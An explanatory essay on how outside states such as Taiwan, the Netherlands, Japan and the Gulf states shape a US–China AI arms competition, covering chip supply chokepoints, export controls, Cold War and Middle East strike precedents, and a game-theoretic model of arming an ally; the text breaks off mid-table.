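# Third-party states in AI arms competition and the effect of compute controls

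## The rivals, the outside states and the chips they depend on

An AI arms competition is a contest in which two states each try to gain a military or strategic advantage over the other by building more capable artificial intelligence or using more of it. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. An outside state, or third party, is neither of the two rivals, but its support, threats or exports can alter the result. Examples include Japan, which is an American ally, and the Netherlands, which makes chip machinery. Such a state can arm one rival for defence, help it to attack, withhold parts that the other needs, or do nothing. Much of its influence depends on compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Only a few firms in a few countries can make those chips, so governments can ration them, which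 they cannot do with ideas or code.

### Why governments see military power in AI

Armies already use AI to choose and hit targets. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped planners pick more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours at the start of the American campaign in February 2026. In earlier tests, a cell of 20 people using Maven worked as fast as the 2,000-person cell that chose targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Ukrainian drones with on-board AI chips can lock on to a moving target and hit it without a link to the pilot, which makes jamming far less effective. These are large gains in speed and manpower, but they have not changed the basic balance between nuclear powers.

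No AI is yet vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one would speed up every other line of military research. They distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure in a single attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat nuclear deterrence too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that stops any retaliation. This is close to what the wider literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others.

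Analysts disagree about whether a lead in AI could ever reach that far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other sceptics expect espionage to erase any advantage soon after it appears. Rendall and his co-authors reply that even an unfounded fear can be dangerous, because a government that expects a disarming first strike may be quick to attack in a crisis. That seems right, and it matters for outside states in particular, because planners in Tokyo or Abu Dhabi have to plan around what Washington and Beijing believe about AI, even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

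The United States and China may not see AI competition the same way. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. "Race" therefore describes American talk better than it describes both sides' conduct.

### The two rivals in late 2026

The United States has far more AI hardware than China. According to October 2026 figures in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch also expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

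The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the last year have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones. China has stayed that close with roughly a seventh of the compute, which is a reason for caution about treating chip counts as a direct measure of AI capability. Qian focuses on perception, reporting that many people in Washington speak of China as "catching up" even when the evaluations show a steady lag, and that nobody Qian asked there could say how large a lead would be enough.

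### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the processors that train large models, but it owns no chip factory and pays other companies to make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at over 60 percent. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share.

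A factory needs lithography machines to turn the design into silicon. These machines use light to print microscopic circuits onto a wafer, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies almost all of them, according to Späth. They contain American components, and the US government has threatened to cut off those parts to press the Netherlands into refusing export licences for China. China has looked for a way around the restrictions, and a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen has reverse-engineered the firm's extreme ultraviolet machines, the type that prints the finest circuits. As of June 2026, it was unclear whether the copy fully worked.

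The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Späth and many others put its share of the most advanced chips at 92 percent, but that number rests partly on a source from 2021. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC. Those shares cover all chips, including those in phones and laptops, so they understate TSMC's hold on AI chips. SMIC's revenue rose by a fifth in the quarter. TrendForce attributes the growth to consumer electronics and secondary chips for AI servers, which is a different business from making the processors.

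The processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes high-bandwidth memory as stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and feed it data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 percent of this market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 percent and the American firm Micron at 18 percent, with rounding. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, therefore supply more than four-fifths of it. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has reached 10 percent of the general market for working memory, up from 4 percent a year earlier, but has no listed share of the high-bandwidth market. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei has no access to foreign memory, its output of compute could be around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

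Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC also does most of this work for the leading AI chips, so a buyer who finds another manufacturer for the processor may still need to have it packaged in Taiwan. Epoch treats advanced packaging, memory and leading-edge processor manufacturing as steps whose capacity can limit the supply of finished chips.

Most of the finished chips go to America. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country by Stanford HAI's count. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together own over 70 percent of global AI compute, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The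 5 percent figure measures something different from the 10 percent above. It counts what Chinese companies own, and omits smuggled chips and any computing that those companies rent abroad.

Several of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by a few firms or states that others cannot soon replace. China controls one near the start of the chain because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, minerals that the electronics industry needs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which let the states that secured it enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. The comparison holds for scarcity but is weaker on use, because chips, unlike uranium, can be used remotely, and a Chinese company can rent a data centre in Malaysia. The American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict such remote access. *Controls In The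 Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the rule requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world if these sell enough remote computing to companies headquartered in China.

### What the outside states hold

Treaty allies have armed forces, bases and a formal commitment to one of the rivals. Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO are on the American side, and North Korea has a defence treaty with China. These allies contribute mainly military and political support in a crisis, and their own safety depends on how the contest ends.

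The four supplier states are Taiwan, which fabricates chips; the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines; South Korea, which makes memory; and Japan, which makes materials, wafers and production equipment. All but Taiwan are treaty allies of the United States. Taiwan has had no American defence treaty since 1980, and China claims its territory. Taiwan's chip industry is something of a substitute for a treaty. Späth describes the "Silicon Shield" as the idea that a Chinese takeover would damage the world economy, including China's, too badly for China to attempt one. This gives Taiwan a reason to keep its most advanced factories at home.

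The Gulf states use their energy and capital to try to attract developers who struggle to get power and permits in America. Their offer depends on stability in the region. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Most of the world's states have none of these things. They can still choose whose systems to buy and whose organisations to join, and some avoid picking a side. Kazakhstan, for example, has signed up to both Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026.

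States in any of these groups may also be middle powers, which have real economic, military or supply-chain strength but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) stresses that dependence goes both ways, since American firms need Dutch machines and Korean memory as much as Japan and Europe need American processors and models. But a cutoff can take effect much faster in one direction than in the other. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user until the controls ended. A Dutch refusal to sell new lithography machines would take far longer to cause harm, because chip factories would keep using the machines they already have.

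Which countries are rivals and which are outside states depends on the contest. In one between India and Pakistan, the United States and China would be very large outside states.

### A few tools from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player has a payoff, a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player after subtracting what the player gave up. In a sequential game, the players move in turn, and each can see earlier moves.

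War is modeled as a contest in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much it arms. In the simplest version, a side with *a* units of arms against an opponent with *b* wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has 7 units and an outside state's ally has 3. The ally holds a prize worth 100 to the rival, and a war would reduce the rival's payoff by 40. An attack succeeds with probability 7/10, so the rival's expected payoff from attacking is 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30. Its payoff from peace is 0, so it attacks.

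Suppose the outside state now moves first and can send arms. Backward induction solves such a game by working out what the last player will do in each situation, then what the player before it will choose, knowing that response. If the outside state sends 7.5 units, the ally has 10.5, the rival's chance of winning drops to 7/17.5, or 40 percent, and an attack is worth 0.4 × 100 − 40 = 0. The rival gains nothing by attacking, so it stays at peace.

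Whether aid is worth the price depends on the outside state's stake, which is how much better off that state is if its ally holds the prize than if the rival does. Suppose the stake is 50, each unit of arms costs 2, and the aid costs 15 in total. Without aid, the ally keeps the prize with probability 0.3, which is worth 15 to the outside state. With aid, the ally keeps it for certain, and the outside state gets 50 − 15 = 35, so it sends the arms. If the stake is only 20, the outside state gets 6 without aid and 5 with it, so it does better to stay out.

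Restricting inputs weakens the rival instead of strengthening the ally. If the outside state could hold the rival to 2 units instead of 7, the rival's chance against an unaided ally would be 2/5, again 40 percent, and an attack would gain it nothing. The outside state would then lose sales and strain relations instead of supplying weapons.

The example is too simple in two ways. First, real states choose how much to arm, and that choice depends on the unit cost of arming, which is what a state pays for one unit of military capability. Subsidies lower that cost for an ally, and chip restrictions can raise it for a rival. Second, the example gives the ally no move of its own, although weapons used to hold off an attack can often be used to launch one. Once the ally can also act, the outside state has a harder problem, because it must decide when to protect its ally, when to back an attack,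 when to restrict the rival's inputs, and when to stay out.

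## Deterring a program, deterring an attack, and backing an ally's offensive

"Supporting an ally" is too vague when the ally can attack as well as defend itself, because it can mean three things. An outside state may threaten the rival to make it stop or slow its AI program, try to keep the rival from attacking the ally, or help the ally attack the rival. These policies depend on different people's decisions, and the outside state bears the burden of each at a different time. Writers sometimes call all three deterrence because each can involve the same weapons and governments.

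### What each act requires

Deterring a program means threatening the rival with harm unless it stops or slows its AI work. The rival's leaders have to believe that the outside state will act if they continue and leave them alone if they stop. Strategists usually reserve "deterrence" for threats that prevent someone from starting something and use "compellence" for threats that make someone change course, so a threat against a program already under way is strictly compellence. It succeeds if the rival makes a change that others can check, such as ending a training run early. Making the threat can take little effort, but if the rival's leaders refuse, the outside state must attack or let everyone see that it was bluffing. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for mutual sabotage between AI powers relies on threats of this kind.

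To deter an attack, the outside state must convince the rival's leaders that attacking the ally would fail or do them more harm than good. It can arm the ally, which takes money in advance even if the rival never meant to attack, or it can promise to fight, which takes few resources unless the rival attacks. If no attack comes, the outside state cannot easily tell whether deterrence worked or the rival never planned to attack.

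A promise to fight works only if the rival believes it. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, calls a threat credible if the state making it would rather fight than lose, and capable if its opponent would rather keep the status quo than fight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the outside state's stake is 50 and that fighting would give it an 80 percent chance of saving the prize for its ally. The expected benefit of fighting is then 0.8 × 50 = 40. If its war losses are 30, the outside state gains 10 by fighting and 0 by letting its ally lose, so its promise is credible. If its war losses are 45, fighting leaves it at −5, and a well-informed rival will ignore the promise. Zagare counts attacks on an ally among the hardest to deter. One reason may be that a state usually has less at stake in its ally's territory than in its own, which lowers the expected benefit of fighting. Arming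 the ally partly avoids the problem, because the ally then does the fighting.

An outside state that backs an offensive must persuade its ally's leaders that attacking with help is better than staying at peace. Ideally, the rival's leaders learn nothing, since a warning would let them move equipment or strengthen their defences. The offensive succeeds if it destroys or captures its target and the rival cannot soon rebuild. The outside state pays for weapons or intelligence before the attack, and it may suffer further losses afterwards if the rival retaliates or other governments hold it responsible. In one game model, the outside state gives up less by providing this help than by deterring an attack on the same ally.

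Helping an ally to develop AI is different from all of these. Chips, electricity or money for a laboratory improve the ally's AI, which the ally may never use against anyone. The help can still affect the chance of war, either by making the ally strong enough to attack or by frightening the rival into a preventive attack, meant to stop the ally from becoming stronger. An outside state joins the fight when its own forces or computer operators attack the rival. It is then at war itself and can no longer leave most of the risk to its ally.

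The rival sees only what the outside state does and must guess why. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, concludes that Mao Zedong meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, while Moscow took it as proof that China had become more aggressive. Gerson also notes that *weishe*, the traditional Chinese word for deterrence, means to intimidate militarily and is closer to what Western strategists call compellence. An American official and a Chinese official who both promise "deterrence" may therefore mean different things.

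### Cases near the boundaries

Suppose an ally hacks a rival's data centre and destroys its cooling system. If the outside state supplied the means of entry and knew the target, it backed an offensive, even though nobody fired a shot. If its own operators helped to run the intrusion, it took part in the attack. If the ally had warned the rival that it would do this unless a training run stopped, the ally was also trying to deter a program, and the attack means that its threat failed. An intrusion that only copies files is espionage and fits none of these categories.

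Sales of chips to an ally for military AI are harder to classify. By default, such a sale supports the ally's AI development. It also helps to deter an attack if the ally uses the chips for something like missile defence, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. It becomes support for an offensive if the seller knows that the ally is planning one and sells the chips to make it possible. But chips bought for missile defence can help to plan air strikes a year later. A seller with no aggressive purpose may still have made an attack worthwhile for its ally, so the seller's intention and the effect of the sale must be judged separately.

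In a quarantine of Taiwan, Chinese ships would stop and inspect traffic to the island without landing troops. Preventing a quarantine counts as deterring an attack if "attack" includes coercion by armed ships. Zagare counts low-level conflicts among those that are very hard to deter, so a quarantine would be difficult to prevent. Once it had begun, making China lift it would be compellence. Japanese warships that escorted freighters through the cordon would join the fight if either side opened fire. If China's aim were to cut American laboratories off from Taiwanese chips, the quarantine would also be an act against the American AI program, carried out against an outside state.

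An outside state backs its ally's strike if it shares intelligence expecting the ally to use it in the strike. Allies share intelligence all the time, so an ally's strike may use shared information without the outside state having backed it. Confirming what the ally already knows can matter as much as telling it something new, because a cabinet that doubts its own spies may vote for an attack after a stronger intelligence service agrees with them.

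### China's nuclear program, 1963–1969

The best records of outside states facing such choices concern nuclear weapons. In January 1963 the American diplomat Averell Harriman suggested to President Kennedy that cooperation with Moscow might force China to stop developing nuclear weapons. That May the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador, who would not discuss it. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) also describes requests from Taiwan, an American ally. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the head of Taiwanese intelligence, sought American backing for military operations against the mainland. Bundy did not want a major war, or an invasion that might bring Moscow and Beijing back together, but he agreed to keep discussing ways to delay China's nuclear work. Soon after China's first nuclear test,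 in October 1964, Chiang's father, President Chiang Kai-shek, challenged the United States to give Taiwan the means to destroy China's nuclear sites.

This was clearly a request to back an ally's offensive, and it came after President Johnson had already decided against confronting China. Burr and Richelson report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that Johnson and his advisers thought the United States could live with a nuclear China, and that a confrontation just before a presidential election might be unwise. Earlier that year, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had objected that the United States could not be sure of destroying China's whole capability and that China could rebuild whatever it lost.

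Five years later, the Soviet Union was the one considering a strike. On 18 August 1969, after months of fighting on the border, a Soviet embassy official named Boris Davydov had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department and asked how the United States would react if the Soviets attacked China's nuclear facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) identifies Davydov as a KGB officer. A friendly answer would have given Moscow American acquiescence. Davydov did not ask for weapons or American participation.

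American officials disagreed about how seriously to take the Soviet question about a strike on China's nuclear arsenal. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that it was probably a curiosity and that the chance of a strike was substantially less than even. In his memo, reproduced in the official collection *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, Rogers wrote that Moscow might hold back because it would risk an all-out war, could not be sure of hitting every Chinese bomb, and would probably see China rebuild its arsenal with more determination. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on another memo that the Soviets would not ask such questions lightly. William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, thought that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's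 bomb.

Kissinger advised against even the appearance of consent. In a memo to Nixon on 29 September, he warned that the Soviets might be using these conversations to suggest to China and the rest of the world that Washington was in on their plans. He proposed instructing American diplomats to deplore reports of a planned strike in their dealings with the Soviets and others, mainly because this could improve relations with China in the long run. Nixon approved. According to Burr, the instructions may not have gone out, because Chinese and Soviet officials were about to begin talks and the danger had receded. The Soviets may have taken American disapproval into account, but Nixon's decision came too late to be a good explanation for why they did not strike.

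Another American action had more visible effects. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would respond to an attack. China had dismissed earlier Soviet threats, but Gerson argues that this disclosure persuaded its leaders that the danger was real, and a few weeks later they agreed to negotiate over the border. In October, Mao and other leaders left Beijing, and China put its nuclear forces on full alert. Gerson calls the episode a rare success for nuclear compellence, but the Soviet threats only obtained border talks, and China kept its nuclear program. Helms made those threats more effective without endorsing them, so an outside state can help one side by publishing what it knows.

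### Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Bush administration photographs of a reactor that Syria was building at Al Kibar, in its eastern desert. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, then told President George W. Bush, "George, I'm asking you to bomb the compound," according to Bush's memoir, as quoted by Ynetnews. Olmert was asking the United States to do the fighting itself, a larger request than Chiang Kai-shek's.

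In *The Silent Strike*, Makovsky (2012) reconstructs Bush's refusal from interviews with about two dozen American and Israeli officials. The CIA was sure the building was a reactor, but it had found no plant to extract plutonium for a bomb and no work on a warhead, so it had low confidence that Syria had an active weapons program. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Bush felt he could not justify an attack on that basis. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared a wider war with Syria and Hezbollah, and others doubted that Americans would accept a third war in the region. Bush also wrote that bombing a country without warning or a stated justification would cause "severe blowback" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, *Waterboarding and other 'Decision Points' in Bush's war on terror*).

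Bush offered to deter the program instead. An American envoy would demand that Syria dismantle the reactor, supervised by the UN Security Council's five permanent members. Olmert turned this down because he expected Syria to stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. Israel attacked alone on the night of 5 September and destroyed the reactor building with 17 tons of explosives. Bush says he did not approve the attack. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Bush did not forbid it either, and that Olmert took this as permission.

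The United States gave limited support to an attack that it had declined to carry out. It knew of the plan, its analysts had checked the Israeli photographs, and Bush had promised to keep the matter secret. Israel valued secrecy because its planners thought Syria's president was less likely to retaliate if he was not publicly humiliated. The United States also stayed quiet afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*. Accounts differ on how early the CIA was involved, though US support was limited on either account. Makovsky writes that Israel informed Washington in April 2007, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* describes intelligence work with the CIA that began in 2004. The aircraft were American F-15s and F-16s, which shows how weapons supplied for an ally's general defence can later be used in an offensive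 that the supplier did not choose.

The United States went much further in Iran. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and more than a week later American aircraft struck three of the nuclear sites. From February 2026 American and Israeli forces both attacked Iran. The United States joined the fighting in both years, so neither is a clear example of an outside state backing an ally from a distance. The motives are also much less certain than those of 1969 or 2007, because the internal papers that would show what Israel asked for and why Washington agreed are still secret.

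The strikes of 2026 also created a risk for states that took no part. Bonnie Yushih Liao, a scholar at Tamkang University in Taiwan, wrote in the Taipei Times that even pre-emptive self-defence requires a demonstrably imminent threat, and that a strike meant to stop a future capability is instead a strategic choice. Liao noted that several legal scholars saw no imminent threat in Iran's case. She worries that Beijing, which already describes Taiwan's growing security ties with Washington as destabilising, could use the American argument itself. The same problem would arise with AI, because an attack on a program that has not yet produced a dangerous system is preventive almost by definition.

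### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defence of studying the nuclear cases, but it gives no reason to expect a strike on an AI program to go as the strike on Al Kibar did.

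Al Kibar was a single building in a desert, whereas the United States has thousands of data centres. Only the largest are suited to training a frontier model, but many smaller ones can run a finished model. Developers can also copy a trained model to another site, so destroying the data centre that produced it may not remove it. Rogers's doubt about hitting every Chinese bomb therefore applies more strongly to software. It applies less to chips, which nobody can copy and which China in particular would struggle to replace. A successful strike on hardware could delay a rival's next model, but it would have much less effect on the models the rival already has.

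Civilian use of a data centre puts bystanders at risk in an attack and also makes military use harder to prove. The same data centre may hold hospital records and run an army's targeting software, and neither use is visible from above. Bush's advisers knew that Al Kibar was a reactor but could not show that it belonged to an active weapons program. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic, expecting a project to build superintelligence to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of a dedicated government laboratory, but it poorly describes the leading American companies, which train general models and sell them to both the public and the government.

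The rivals in an AI contest may also already have nuclear weapons. Syria had none in 2007, and there was no public evidence that Iran had any ready for use in 2026. China had them in 1969, and the Soviet Union did not strike. These few cases cannot establish a rule, but none is a precedent for bombing the program of a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as both the United States and China could.

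Katzke and Futerman still think a government might risk attacking if it expected the rival's AI to make the government's own nuclear forces useless. In their scenario, it would attack data centres and chip factories, and could hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. A nuclear-armed rival could directly threaten an outside state that backed such an attack, a danger Washington did not face over Syria. Taiwan's chip factories could make it a target even if it backed nobody.

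## A model in which deterring an attack costs more than starting one

*War and Peace: Third-Party Intervention in Conflict* (Chang, Potter and Sanders, 2007) presents an economic model of two parties that want the same territory and an outside party that can make arms cheaper for one of them. In this model, helping an ally to attack costs less than protecting it. The paper is not about AI, but its mathematics would be the same for any prize that one side holds and the other wants. A reader can therefore apply it to an AI contest after deciding what the territory and the arms represent.

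### What territory and arms would mean in an AI contest

The closest equivalent to territory is the lead, meaning having the most capable AI and the power that comes with it. One rival holds the lead, and the other may attack to take it or end it, for example by stealing the leader's models or destroying its data centres. This comparison holds only if the lead is very valuable. Katzke and Futerman point out that the argument for racing to superintelligence rests on the assumption that whoever builds it first gains a decisive military advantage. If AI spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could keep rough military parity, and there would be no decisive lead to fight over.

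*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence between two countries and represents the size of the prize as W, the winner's advantage, which lies between 0 and 1. A country that wins safely gets 1, and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W. The loser therefore gets nothing if W is 1, but still gets 0.8 if W is 0.2, which leaves the countries competing over only 0.2. The chance of winning depends on relative strength, as it does in the 2007 paper, but small differences can matter much more. When technological uncertainty is close to zero, the country with even the smallest lead in capability is certain to win.

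Arms would be whatever a side buys to improve its chance of keeping or taking the lead, including chips, data centres, cyber units, guards and air defences. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national power in AI, counts electricity, water and AI infrastructure among a country's significant needs, and allows for a competitor that tries to prevent the country from improving its position. It also stresses that some inputs take much longer to add than others, whereas in the 2007 game arms appear as soon as a party pays for them. An outside state helping an ally through a crisis could deliver chips far sooner than a power station, so the game fits the supply of chips better than the supply of electricity.

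A subsidy is then anything that makes those arms cheaper for the ally. Money for weapons is the plainest example, but cheap Gulf electricity or early access to Taiwanese chips would also lower what a state pays per unit of capability. The literal and AI readings overlap only in Taiwan, because the disputed territory contains TSMC's chip factories.

### The parts of the model

The 2007 paper by Chang, Potter and Sanders extends a two-player game from *Civil Conflict* (Gershenson and Grossman, 2000) by adding an outside party that chooses how much to help. Gershenson and Grossman studied why a challenger's victory ends some civil wars and only interrupts others, focusing on how much each group values political dominance and on the technology of fighting.

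Call the outside state's ally party 1 and the rival party 2. They have G₁ and G₂ units of arms, and their chances of ending up with the prize are

p₁ = G₁/(G₁ + γG₂) and p₂ = γG₂/(G₁ + γG₂).

This formula adds a parameter, γ (gamma), to the simple contest formula used earlier, which economists call a contest success function. γ measures how effective the rival's arms are. If γ is 2, one unit of the rival's arms counts for as much as two of the ally's. Chang, Sanders and Walia (2010), in *Conflict persistence and the role of third-party interventions*, illustrate a difference in effectiveness with the German victory in France in 1940, when the two sides had roughly equal military resources and the Germans had better tactics. In AI, better algorithms could give the rival a higher γ, since they get more out of the same chips.

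The prize is worth V₁ to the ally and V₂ to the rival. A unit of arms costs the rival 1 and the ally 1/(1 + M)^θ, where M is the outside state's subsidy and θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how well the subsidy works. The subsidy has diminishing returns. If θ is 1/2, a subsidy of 3 halves the ally's unit cost, but halving it again takes a total subsidy of 15.

The outside state gets S₁ if its ally ends up with the prize and S₂ if the rival does, so its expected payoff is

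p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ − M.

One of the two must end up with the prize, so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the payoff equals S₂ + p₁(S₁ − S₂) − M. The outside state can change p₁ and M but not S₂, so its decision depends on its stake, D = S₁ − S₂.

The outside state's payoff depends on who holds the prize and what the subsidy costs, and peace adds nothing to it. In their 2010 review, Chang and colleagues call this the realist view of intervention and contrast it with models in which the outside party wants to stop the fighting. They give the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan as an example, because internal documents show that Moscow was protecting its own security and not trying to bring peace to the region. But a government can want both security and peace. Potter, who co-wrote the 2007 paper, and Scott suggest in *Issues in third-party intervention research and the role of destruction in conflict* (2010) that future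 models should let an outside party value both peace and its ally's possession of a territory.

The outside state first commits to a subsidy. The party that holds the prize then buys arms, and the challenger buys arms last, after seeing both choices. "Peace" in this model means that the challenger buys no arms and so does not attack, even if the holder is heavily armed.

The calculations below all use the same invented numbers, which are not estimates for the United States, China or anyone else. The two sides' arms are equally effective (γ = 1), the prize is worth 1 to the ally and 3 to the rival, and θ is 1/2. The ally is weak because it values the prize less and is therefore willing to spend less on the fight.

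### When the ally holds the prize

Here the rival is the challenger and moves last, so the solution starts with the rival's decision. The rival buys arms as long as each extra unit, which costs 1, adds more than 1 to its expected winnings. Its first unit adds γV₂/G₁, which shrinks as the ally buys more arms. Once G₁ reaches γV₂, even the first unit adds no more than it costs, so the rival stays at peace. In the example, the ally needs 3 units to deter an attack.

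If the ally has fewer than that, the rival arms until total effort, G₁ + γG₂, equals √(γV₂G₁). The ally can work this out in advance. Its chance of keeping the prize is therefore √(G₁/(γV₂)), and it chooses G₁ to make

V₁√(G₁/(γV₂)) − G₁/(1 + M)^θ

as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

G₁ = V₁²(1 + M)^(2θ)/(4γV₂).

Without a subsidy, the ally in the example buys only 1/12 of a unit. The rival responds with 5/12, so total effort is 1/2 and the ally keeps the prize with probability 1/6. Buying 3 units would make the ally safe but would cost 3, and the prize is worth only 1 to it, so it is sensible for an ally on its own to give up most of the prize.

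A subsidy changes this by making arms cheaper. The outside state needs M to be large enough for the ally to choose γV₂ units of its own accord, which happens when (1 + M)^θ reaches 2γV₂/V₁. The deterrence threshold is therefore

M = (2γV₂/V₁)^(1/θ) − 1.

In the example this is 6² − 1 = 35. The ally's unit cost falls to 1/6, so 3 units now cost it 0.5, and the rival does not attack. The outside state has made the ally arm 36 times as heavily as it would have alone.

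The outside state may not be willing to pay that much. Below the threshold, the ally's chance of keeping the prize is (1 + M)^θ × V₁/(2γV₂), which in the example is √(1 + M)/6. The first small amounts of aid raise this chance by 1/12 per unit of subsidy, so an outside state with a stake of 12 or less sends nothing. With a larger stake it sends some aid, but the rival still attacks. For instance, an outside state with a stake of 36 sends a subsidy of 8, which raises the ally's chance from 1/6 to 1/2.

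Because returns diminish, the last unit of subsidy before the threshold raises the ally's chance by only 1/72. The outside state therefore goes all the way to 35 if its stake is 72 or more. The general condition is

D ≥ (1/θ)(2γV₂/V₁)^(1/θ).

*A theory of competing interventions by external powers in intrastate conflicts* (Chang and Sellak, 2022) gives the same condition, with γ set to 1, for a government whose only backer is protecting it from rebels. If the outside state's stake is exactly 72, sending 35 to deter an attack leaves it 72 − 35 = 37 better off than if the rival held the prize. Staying out would leave it 72/6 = 12 better off on average. With a larger stake, it would still send only 35, because that already makes its ally certain to keep the prize.

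### When the rival holds the prize

Now the rival arms first and the ally decides whether to attack. The ally stays at peace if its first unit of arms would gain it no more than the unit costs. This requires the rival to have enough arms that γG₂ is at least V₁(1 + M)^θ. With no subsidy, the rival in the example needs 1 unit, and it buys exactly that because spending 1 lets it keep a prize worth 3. The ally does not attack, but it would if its arms were slightly cheaper and the rival did not respond.

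The rival does do something about it. It has seen the subsidy before it buys its own arms, so a small subsidy leads it to buy more and the peace holds. If the outside state sends 1.25, for example, the ally's unit cost falls to 2/3, and the rival raises its arms to 1.5 units. Beyond that point the rival stops keeping up. Another unit of arms would cost 1 and would save it only a small risk of losing the prize, so it accepts the risk. The ally then attacks. The general attack threshold is

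M = (γV₂/2V₁)^(1/θ) − 1,

which in the example is 1.5² − 1 = 1.25. War breaks out here even though everyone understands the situation perfectly. The rival could still deter the ally and decides that it is not worth the money.

Above the threshold, the rival's arms are

G₂ = γV₂²/(4V₁(1 + M)^θ).

They fall as the subsidy grows. At a subsidy of 8 the rival has 0.75 units, half as many as at the threshold. The ally's chance of taking the prize is 1 − γV₂/(2V₁(1 + M)^θ), or 1 − 1.5/√(1 + M) in the example. Equation (24) of the published paper appears to contain a misprint, with √γ where the algebra gives γ. Later formulas for an attacking ally repeat the error, but it doesn't affect either threshold and makes no difference when γ is 1.

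At the attack threshold, one more unit of subsidy adds 2/9 to the ally's chance of success. By the paper's condition, the outside state causes a war if that is worth more to it than the unit costs, which means a stake above 4.5. In general form:

D > (1/θ)(γV₂/2V₁)^(1/θ).

This condition applies only to the next unit of subsidy. The outside state must also recover the first 1.25, which gave its ally no chance of winning, so a stake barely above 4.5 would not be enough in practice.

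The same subsidies have very different effects in the two situations:

| Subsidy | Ally's unit cost of arming | Ally's chance of keeping a prize it holds | Ally's chance of taking a prize the rival holds |
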